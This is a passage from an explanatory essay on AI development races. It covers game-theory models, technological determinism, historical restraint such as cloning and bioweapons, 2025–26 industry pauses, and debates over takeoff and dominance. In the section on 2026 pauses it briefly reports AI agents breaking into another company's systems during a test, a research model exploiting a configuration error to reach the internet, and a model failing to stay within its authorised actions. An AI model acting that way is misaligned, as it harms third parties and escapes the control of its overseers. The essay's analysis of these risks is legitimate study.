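With μ = 1, two teams with full enmity (e = 1) choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. If enmity among the five falls to 0.2, then ne = 5 × 0.2 = 1, s = 1 and the model predicts no disaster, which makes five teams with low enmity safer than two with full enmity.

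Armstrong and colleagues also analysed two versions of the model in which teams know more. In the second version, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. The most capable team always wins in the third version, but the size of its lead determines how much safety it chooses. If it leads the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Overtaking is just not worth the extra danger when s − Δ = s(1 − e), so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader is therefore less careful when the race is close.

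The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.2** | 0% | 54% | 39% |

The bottom row is the most surprising. Ignorant teams on good terms already take every precaution, so knowledge can only make some of them less careful, when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions. Which of the other two is worse depends on enmity and on how much skill matters.

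In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI research was close to the ignorant case, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test scores when they release a model, so their rivals have a much better idea of who is ahead, which in this model makes disaster more likely. Secrecy may not solve the problem, because Armstrong and colleagues also warned that it can undermine the trust teams need to agree to slow down.

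The model is deliberately simple. Its creators acknowledged that enmity could differ between pairs of teams, that teams might have only a rough idea of each other's strength, and that a more realistic race would develop over time. No one can measure e or μ for the companies and governments involved, so the percentages in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also assumes that any team can achieve total safety by giving up enough speed. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe at any speed, even the friendliest teams would be in danger.

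The model also can't show how a singularity might come about through people who wanted something else, because it assumes that every team is trying to build a powerful AI and that none can stay out of the race. It does show how a disaster might come about even though no team wants one. Every team assigns disaster a value of zero, yet two hostile teams would knowingly accept a risk of up to 50%.

### How competition selects technologies

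These models assume a fixed set of players and predict what they will choose. Over longer periods, competition can also determine which players remain. The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a 2015 article on technological determinism around this idea.

Dafoe treated determinism as a family of claims that differ on how far technology develops on its own and how far it shapes society. He thought these claims could be compatible with the opposing view, that social groups shape technology through their choices, because the two may hold at different scales. On a small scale, engineers, customers and officials make many choices about a technology that could have gone another way, such as the shape of a country's electric plugs. Over a century and across the world, it is much harder to imagine every major power doing without electricity.

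Dafoe explains the large-scale pattern by "military–economic adaptationism", the idea that military and economic competition limits the paths along which technology and society can develop. Historians of technology have long said that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, or use it in ways that bring them no advantage. But once one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others eventually have to adopt it too, or lose their resources to the group that did.

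No group has to foresee where competition leads. A society may adopt a machine out of curiosity, religion or error, but if the machine makes that society stronger, its use spreads anyway. However, competition can only select a technology that somebody has already developed, and only where groups are in contact and one can threaten or outbid another.

There is some statistical evidence that rivalry between states has this effect. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argued that leaders promote new technology because they fear that a backward country will be open to attack or coercion. They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. If so, the pressure Dafoe described is weaker when one country dominates. However, most states rely on technology invented abroad, so this is mainly evidence about copying.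 Countries that bought foreign railways already knew that railways worked, which would not be true of the first country to build a superintelligence.

Critics object that talk of unstoppable technology takes away citizens' power to decide. Dafoe answered in the same interview that people who want to influence history need an accurate idea of what is possible, so they can put their effort where it will have a lasting effect. He now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and any company in a race has an interest in believing the race would go on without it. But he published the theory years before he joined.

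### A future that almost nobody would choose

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers, so their societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. Stone Age people could not have agreed to prevent this, because they had no means of coordinating across the world.

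Not every by-product would count as an evolutionary future. A singularity that rival companies produced without aiming for it wouldn't count if people would gladly have chosen it. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market, doesn't count either.

Assadi sees two ways in which competition could permanently determine the future. Technology might stop advancing, and the practices that were advantageous at that point could stay advantageous indefinitely. Or competition might change what the competitors themselves want. His example is a population of digital minds that are easy to copy and modify. Those that worked hardest would spread, and after many rounds of copying, the minds running the world might have goals that no one had intended at the start. Even a successful agreement to end the competition would then come too late, because the minds making it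 would already have the new goals.

He argues that at least one of three conditions would have to hold to prevent such a future:

- **A world government**, which could forbid practices that are advantageous but harmful.
- **Strong multilateral coordination**, in which separate states achieve the same thing by agreement, as they largely did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- **A strong defensive advantage**, which would let a community ignore its competitors safely. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this kind of protection from farming societies.

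If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of being met when the earlier ones fail must therefore accept a probability of at least 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would have to give each condition a chance of about 80%, or be almost sure of one of them. Assadi didn't defend a particular figure, but argued that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs about the future. The calculation assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its machines, so the overall probability is lower if it might not. Meeting a condition also only makes choice possible, because a world government could have the power to stop a harmful practice and fail to use it.

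The argument is weakest in assuming that competition always wins without these conditions. Assadi himself noted that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks they would be more competitive if they didn't. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without obviously being the most advantageous available. He suspects that this freedom is temporary. It exists partly because people are now rich enough to afford some inefficiency, and population growth might eventually reduce them to subsistence again. It also exists because technology changes too quickly for any set of practices to remain the best long enough to drive out the rest.

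For the second reason, selection explains the long approach to a singularity better than it explains the event itself. Farming took thousands of years to replace hunting and gathering, while a hard takeoff would be over in months at most. Few countries or companies would disappear in that time for failing to adopt a new machine. They might still rush to build one because they expected to fall behind, and the payoff tables and the race model require only that expectation.

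## Can those who drive development choose to stop or slow it?

A decision to restrain a technology can affect whether it ever arrives, when it arrives, what arrives before it, and who controls it first. Most people who call a technology inevitable mean only that it will eventually arrive, and many of them grant that laws can delay it. But a delay can also change what arrives before the technology and who controls it first. If a safeguard needs five more years of research and the dangerous machine is two years away, delaying the machine by four years lets the safeguard arrive a year before it.

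The difference between delay and prevention is also one of degree. Suppose countries agree not to build a machine, and the agreement has a 2% chance of breaking down in any given year. Its chance of lasting fifty years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and its chance of lasting a century is about 13%. The agreement will almost certainly fail eventually, but it would last fifty years on average, long enough for most people now working on AI to retire. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspected that people who worry about AI often treat a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all.

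### Simultaneous invention

An inventor who gives up may not prevent an invention, because someone else may make it. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 cases in which several people had independently made the same invention or discovery at about the same time. Five men had claims to inventing the steamboat and six to inventing the electric railway. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010).

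They meant that a discovery becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton later stated those preconditions more fully as the accumulation of the necessary knowledge and tools, and the attention of enough investigators to the problem. The second condition leaves room for choice, because laws, funding and reputations influence which problems researchers work on.

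If ten teams work independently on the same invention and each has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If one team quits on principle, the chance is still 96%. But if a law or a shift in opinion cuts every team's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 40%. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that a society cannot influence all of them at once.

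The list also contains only inventions that somebody made. Projects that people drop early leave few traces, and Chappidi and Singh (*To Build or Not to Build?*, 2026) note that outsiders still see little of how developers decide whether to build an AI system. Kelly, who believes the broad course of technology is inevitable, admitted in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof would require rerunning history and getting the same result.

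### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, have made a much bolder case. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will still reach the valley floor. Their argument has five steps:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose.
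2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention.
3. Societies can give up a technology if it has a good substitute or if its advantages come slowly, but not if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely will offer such advantages, and AI that only assists them is no substitute.
5. Somebody will therefore build it, and the only choice is whether to help or to wait for others.

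For the second step, they cite Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who discovered the process still used to produce the world's aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic in 1886. They also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained the model. For the third, they point out that Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Countries could do without nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them.

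The fourth step rests on an argument about scale. Someone using a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. That is a good reason to expect large profits from full automation, but it doesn't follow that no government could tax, license or forbid it.

Mechanize's founders have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The company develops simulated workplaces for training AI, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable". An engineer who believes that refusing would change nothing is easier to recruit. In *You Better Mechanize*, a blog post on the company's launch, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that founding it made sense given the founders' beliefs, but he rejected several of them, including that the dangers of AI will be easy to deal with.

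Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* is the most detailed reply. Drago has an interest too, since he co-founded an AI startup and wants talented engineers to build tools that assist workers. He disputes the claim that all societies arrive at the same technologies, using the example of the peoples of Mesoamerica, who put wheels on toys but never built carts, although they had long, straight roads. This shows that a society can have an invention and not use it for centuries. But the Aztecs lost to an invader with better weapons, and the Spanish brought carts, so the example fits Dafoe's view that competition eventually forces adoption.

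Drago's second objection is harder to answer. Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously when they become possible, but later limit this to technologies with overwhelming advantages. If we can tell that a technology has such advantages only by seeing whether people adopted it, no example could count against the theory. They can avoid this problem by naming the technology in advance, as they do with full automation, but they give no date by which it must arrive.

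He also argued that choices have repeatedly changed the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal. In AI, Google published the design behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret, and donors who expected no return paid for OpenAI's early work. These examples concern when a technology developed and who developed it. None shows that people could have prevented modern AI, which is the claim Barnett and colleagues care about most.

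### Technologies that people declined

Grace thinks economic forces are weaker than most people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also lists valuable technologies that people deliberately slowed for safety or ethical reasons. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

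Most of the technologies on her list arrived eventually or are in use somewhere, so they are better evidence that a technology can be delayed than that it can be prevented. Her other argument for prevention is that people avoid some things without a treaty, such as eating sand, because doing them is bad for the person who does them. Likewise, if building a superintelligence would probably kill its builders, good information about that risk might be enough to stop them.

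In one of Grace's games, a player must spend 1 unit to build a dangerous AI. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but if either builds, there is a chance *d* of a disaster in which each player loses 10.

- If the rival holds back, building yields 10(1 − d) − 10d − 1 = 9 − 20d, and holding back yields 0.
- If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10d, and holding back yields −10.

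A player should therefore always build if d is below 45%, do whatever the rival does if d is between 45% and 90%, and never build if d is above 90%. Both thresholds depend on invented payoffs. If extinction is much worse than losing to a rival, the 45% threshold falls but the 90% threshold does not, because once the rival builds, the chance of disaster is d whatever the player does. The game does show that having a rival is no reason to race if the danger is great enough. But people who build AI tend to think the danger is lower than that, or that they can manage it better than their competitors.

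The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them with rough estimates of their value.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
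|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, especially after accidents |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards risk blame for harm but get little credit for saving time |

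These sums are large enough to matter to any government, but most of the money would not have gone to whoever made the decision. A vaccine company could not have collected the trillions the world would have saved by ending the pandemic sooner. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that this is the biggest reason to doubt the cases. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they face a stronger temptation.

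The cases still show how restraint works. Countries that stopped building reactors also stopped learning how to build them cheaply, which made reactors even less attractive. In geoengineering, a taboo among a fairly small group of scientists was enough to hold back research for decades. But the taboo was fragile, and after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

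A taboo of that kind would be hard to create around AI, which already has a huge body of research and many people whose careers depend on it. AI Impacts also warned that inspectors might be unable to tell a data centre training a dangerous AI from one updating a search engine. Restraint that works for reactors may not be enough for AI, since two reactors are roughly twice as risky as one, while a single AI could endanger everybody.

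### Human reproductive cloning

In 1996, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. It took them 277 attempts to get one lamb. After they announced the result in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and many countries later made it a crime to produce a cloned baby. No binding worldwide treaty followed. Governments disagreed about whether to allow cloned embryos for medical research, so the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. The US House of Representatives passed a ban twice, but the Senate never did.

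Despite these gaps, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human. A company linked to a religious movement claimed in 2002 to have cloned one, but it never let independent scientists test the child. The restraint has lasted about thirty years, which is longer than the period most AI forecasts cover.

Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as an apparent counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give any country a competitive advantage. They are right that this makes it a poor test for AI. Very few people had to give up anything they badly wanted when they went without cloning. A clone takes as long to grow up as any other child and might turn out to be ordinary, and the risk of miscarriages and deformities puts off most parents and doctors.

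Cloning techniques also kept improving. In 2013, a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. Countries had banned cloning a person but allowed research that brought scientists closer to doing it, so the ban is now easier to break than it was in 1997. A ban on superintelligence that allowed everything short of it would also become easier to break over time.

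One person can cheat, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui showed in 2018 when he revealed that he had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and there was no rush to copy him. Punishment after the event was enough because the harm was limited to a few children, but it would be no use against someone who had built an uncontrollable machine.

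### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a better test, because a great power gave up an arsenal it had already built. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. His advisers thought that germs added little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons, and that American research could help poorer countries acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it set up no inspections.

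The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and soon afterwards began a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that pretended to make civilian medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected that the programme existed but could not prove it until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

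Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only when he visited former American weapons sites in 1991 and found nothing. The United States had stopped, but without inspections it could not convince the Soviet Union. Such distrust can keep two countries racing even if both would prefer to stop.

The treaty did not prevent the weapons, but it may have affected who had them. Most countries never started a programme, and the taboo made it harder for those that did to recruit scientists or buy equipment openly. The Soviet Union also gained surprisingly little from its programme, partly because a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. The owner of a secret AI system could gain more from cheating, by using it to design weapons or break into networks without revealing that it existed.

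Both technologies were much less useful than AI is expected to be. Cloning had little practical value, and biological weapons duplicated a capability that superpowers already had. Neither case refutes the claim that societies cannot forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages. But the history of nuclear weapons, which do have such advantages, is more mixed than Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. Only nine countries have them today, though many more could have built them. Treaties, threats and alliances did not determine whether the weapons would exist, but they had a large effect on which countries have them.

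### Promises and pauses in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement had no legal force, and the leading companies continued their work.

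Four months later, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As Vinge's argument predicts, a company that considered the technology dangerous had concluded that there was little point in stopping alone.

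OpenAI then stopped some of its work, although it had not promised to. In July, its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

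A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had tightened its security during the pause and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), cut the models off from the internet. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, because in tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

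These decisions show that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable work within days, even with rivals close behind and no law requiring it. But OpenAI was responding to faults in its own systems and restarted once it had dealt with them, which is different from giving up development. Shelving a finished model was probably a greater sacrifice, though a company also has selfish reasons not to sell a product that ignores its instructions.

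By then the heads of the companies were calling for a general slowdown. The phrase "pacing the frontier" was in use by August, and employees of AI companies used it as the title of an open letter. If Drago is right that only a small number of people can advance the most powerful systems, employees have unusual leverage. They may soon lose it, because AI is taking over more of their work. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators, industry coordination and international cooperation. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support.

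Others doubted their motives. A company near the front gains if everyone stops where they are, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) analyzed whether the proposal was a safety measure or a strategic retreat. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, the response in China was to call it a "Cold War tactic". President Trump, quoted in the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026), refused to cooperate for his own reasons. His refusal made a mandatory slowdown in the United States unlikely, but it is not evidence that one would have failed, since he chose not to try.

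In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions). No incident had forced the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic, which had withdrawn a promise to pause, still delayed training even though, by his account, it had no commanding lead.

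It is harder to estimate how much progress the delay prevents. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* includes an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work would produce as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, so the loss is smaller. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. That may matter more than the six weeks, because it changes the order in which capabilities and safeguards arrive. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement,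 though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

Amodei still called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wanted Congress to block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless their safety had improved to match. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race too.

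### Evidence that would favour determinism or choice

Public statements are weak evidence, because executives can call for restraint without expecting any. The results of attempts at restraint are more informative, and different results help answer different questions.

| Question | Would favour determinism | Would favour choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it arrives | Somebody builds superintelligence despite a worldwide ban with serious inspections | Several countries could build it and none does for decades |
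| When it arrives | Rivals make up for every pause, and overall progress stays on trend | Progress slows across the industry and stays slow |
| What comes first | Safeguards lag equally far behind however much companies spend on them | Companies that move staff and money to safety finish the safeguards before the models that need them |
| Who has it first | Careful companies lose their place to careless ones | Laws and controls on computer chips keep careless developers out |

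Only the first row addresses the strong form of determinism that Barnett and colleagues defend, and by early December 2026 no government had attempted such a ban. The pauses that year are relevant to the second and third rows, but they lasted between eleven days and six weeks, too short to show up clearly in the industry's rate of progress.

The view that competition leaves companies no choice faces a modest test in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If it does so while competitors release stronger models, that will be hard to reconcile with this view. If it starts training on schedule with the safety work unfinished, determinists can fairly count that as evidence for their position.

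## When does rapid progress put one actor far ahead of all others?

In the 1998 symposium, Anders Sandberg asked whether technology grows faster than it spreads. If each advance makes the next one easier to reach, and knowledge spreads slowly, small differences between groups become large ones. Rich countries can pay for more scientists and engineers than poor ones, so they tend to get the next round of inventions first. But if knowledge spreads fast enough, the groups behind catch up before the leaders get far ahead.

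Sandberg thought strong forces spread knowledge and technology. Scientists publish their results, which even people who have contributed nothing can read. People who trade information keep what they give away, unlike people who trade goods. New products also seemed to be reaching the public faster. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone a "yuppie's teddy bear" because hardly anyone but the rich owned one, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population did. However, faster adoption narrows differences only if it outpaces the arrival of new technologies. People with valuable knowledge may also trade it mostly with each other.

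A small group also can't get ahead in every field it needs, because that would take so many specialists that the group would no longer be small. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology by itself was somewhere between the population of a small country and the whole world economy.

He then considered "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He thought a technology would have to meet four conditions:

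- No other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- Its owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing it or anything that competes with it.
- Its owner can detect attempts to do so.
- Its owner is clearly willing to use it to dominate others, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons failed this test because the United States could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology (manufacturing with atomic precision) to fail it too, since competing groups would work on them and early prototypes would appear before the finished versions.

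A dominant technology is rarer than a decisive strategic advantage because it requires willingness as well as the ability to dominate. The condition about detection may be too strict, because an owner who could defeat any rival after it appeared would not need to find it beforehand.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the follower L months behind. If capability doubles every T months, the leader has completed L/T more doublings than the follower, so

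leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/T)

| | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 month behind** | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| **4 months behind** | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| **12 months behind** | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A four-month lag therefore leaves the leader twice as capable when T is four months, and 16 times as capable when T is one month. If faster diffusion also cuts the lag to one month, the ratio returns to 2. In these terms, Sandberg's question is whether T falls faster than L.

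If the follower's lag and the doubling time both stay constant, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant too. But the ratio grows if the doubling time keeps halving, as it might if AI did more and more of the research. Suppose the leader starts at a capability of 1 and takes eight months to double it, then four, two and one months for the next three doublings. After twelve months, the leader reaches 4 and a follower four months behind reaches 2. Three months later, the leader is at 16, while the follower has not yet reached 4. The follower is still four months behind, but the leader now completes more doublings in that time.

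Whether doubling times would shrink like this is disputed. In his contribution to the symposium, Robin Hanson pointed out that computers had been making engineers more productive, and in that sense "smarter", for decades. This hadn't accelerated Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, because the engineers' design problems had also become harder.

A lead in capability also does not give an equal lead in power. Suppose half the time needed to produce a new weapon goes into thinking and half into building and testing. An AI that did the thinking 16 times as fast would cut the total time to 0.5 + 0.5/16, or 53% of what it was, so its owner would get the weapon about 1.9 times as fast. Max More, a philosopher who also wrote for the symposium, made a similar argument when he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would need money,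 machines and the cooperation of others, and would have to work mostly at the pace of slower organisations.

How much the extra thinking helps depends on what the leader is trying to make. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that forecasters have thought carefully about how good AI might become, but not about how hard particular technologies are to develop. A nuclear weapon, for example, is much harder for anyone to make than an axe.

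Conversely, a small ratio can be decisive. If a lead of a few weeks let one country find a way to disable all its rivals' missiles, it would hardly matter that its AI was only twice as capable as theirs. The formula measures how far ahead the leader is, but not whether the leader can do something decisive that its rivals can't yet do.

### Can an innovator do without everyone else?

The formula treats the leader as if it made all its own progress. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky* (self-sufficiency), argued that this is the usual mistake of people who expect a small group to take over the world. He thought futurists unconsciously picture the self-sufficient tribes in which humans evolved, although people are now rich because they depend on strangers all over the world.

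He did not rule out very fast growth, because growth had accelerated before. By his figures, the world economy doubled every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, and about every 15 years in the past century. But the parts of the world economy grow together. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, and the industry keeps succeeding partly because a richer world can spend more on chip design. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

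To take over, one small group would need a technology with two unusual properties. Progress in it would have to depend only on advances the group could keep making by itself, and that progress alone would have to be enough to overpower everyone else. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

He used nanotechnology to show how easily people overestimate a single advance. Manufacturing accounted for about 15% of economic output, and the machines and buildings used in manufacturing for about 5%. Control over individual atoms would directly make only that 5% cheap. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would also require factories that handled their own quality control, waste and errors, which would take far better AI than anyone had.

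Yudkowsky (1999) partly agreed at the time. Replying to Hanson on a mailing list, he wrote that a sudden takeover would probably need at least a small country or a very large corporate laboratory, and more likely a large country, unless AI could already do much of the design work.

That exception became central when the two men debated the subject on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that dependence on others keeps an advance from becoming a crisis. Someone who shows a 50% improvement in a laboratory still has to build a factory before the improvement makes a difference, and rivals can use that time to respond. A group that had "swallowed" its supply chain, so that it could make everything it needed automatically, would not have to wait.

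He imagined a world in which researchers are uploads, copies of human minds that run on computers at ten thousand times human speed. One state finds a way to make its uploads 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else. In those fifty minutes, its uploads can do almost a year of thinking and might find two more improvements of the same size. Together with the first, these would make them about 3.4 times as fast (1.5³).

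Hanson answered that automated production need not be local, since groups might each automate a different part of the work and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer calculates on its own general-purpose chips and seldom sends hard problems to distant specialised ones, even though sending information costs almost nothing. That example is less convincing now, because people routinely send their hardest computing tasks to data centres full of specialised AI chips. Those chips also come from a supply chain spread over many countries. So far, AI development looks more like the interdependence Hanson described than like one group bringing its whole supply chain in-house. Automated research could change that, though it would still depend on someone making the chips.

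### Yudkowsky's three landscapes

Hanson thought that talking about the danger might contribute to it. In the 2008 debate he defined a "total tech war" as a race in which each side thinks the other is committed to total victory, and so refuses to share anything. Such a war exists once a substantial group believes in it. Hanson said people were too ready to see technology this way, and pointed to many wasteful projects that governments had funded because their region supposedly had to win some race.

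Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on the technology as well as on what people believe, and distinguished three landscapes. In a smooth one, nobody can get far enough ahead to dominate, even if nobody shares. In a steep one, a participant that shares nothing can get far ahead through something like compound interest, but if everyone shares, the leader controls only a small fraction of total progress. In a landscape with upward cliffs, a single discovery can put one participant far above the others, even if they all shared everything until the day before.

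| | If everyone shares | If everyone hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | Nobody can dominate | Nobody can dominate |
| **Steep** | Nobody can dominate | One participant pulls ahead and can dominate |
| **Upward cliffs** | One participant may still be able to dominate | One participant may be able to dominate |

Developers' expectations can be self-fulfilling only in the steep landscape, because it is the only one where sharing determines whether anyone can dominate. If developers expect a fight for dominance, they hoard their discoveries and one of them gets far ahead, which confirms their fear. If they expect ordinary commerce, they share enough to prevent this. In a smooth landscape, frightened developers may waste money on secrecy, but none of them gains the power to dominate. On a cliff, trust does not prevent domination, because whoever makes the crucial discovery can stop sharing.

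The three landscapes need different precautions. Publishing research and selling it widely would keep developers close together on a slope, but would not protect anyone from a cliff and might help more people reach it.

Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology in the steep landscape and AI among the cliffs, and Hanson wanted to know why. Hanson accepted that an AI's architecture, or basic design, can affect how fast it improves. He found it hardest to believe that an AI could go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, which is far shorter than one team's usual lead over another or the time others need to react.

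Hanson himself described one way a cliff could form. To emulate a human brain, researchers would need good scans, good models of brain cells and cheap computers. If the scans and models were ready first, uploads would replace workers gradually as computers got cheaper. But if the last piece of the model arrived when computers were already very cheap, the group that found it could run uploads for far less than human wages and gain enormous wealth. Cliffs are therefore most likely when one ingredient is missing and the others are already well advanced. If developers use each new ingredient as soon as it becomes available, progress should be more gradual.

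### Can a slow takeoff leave one actor far ahead?

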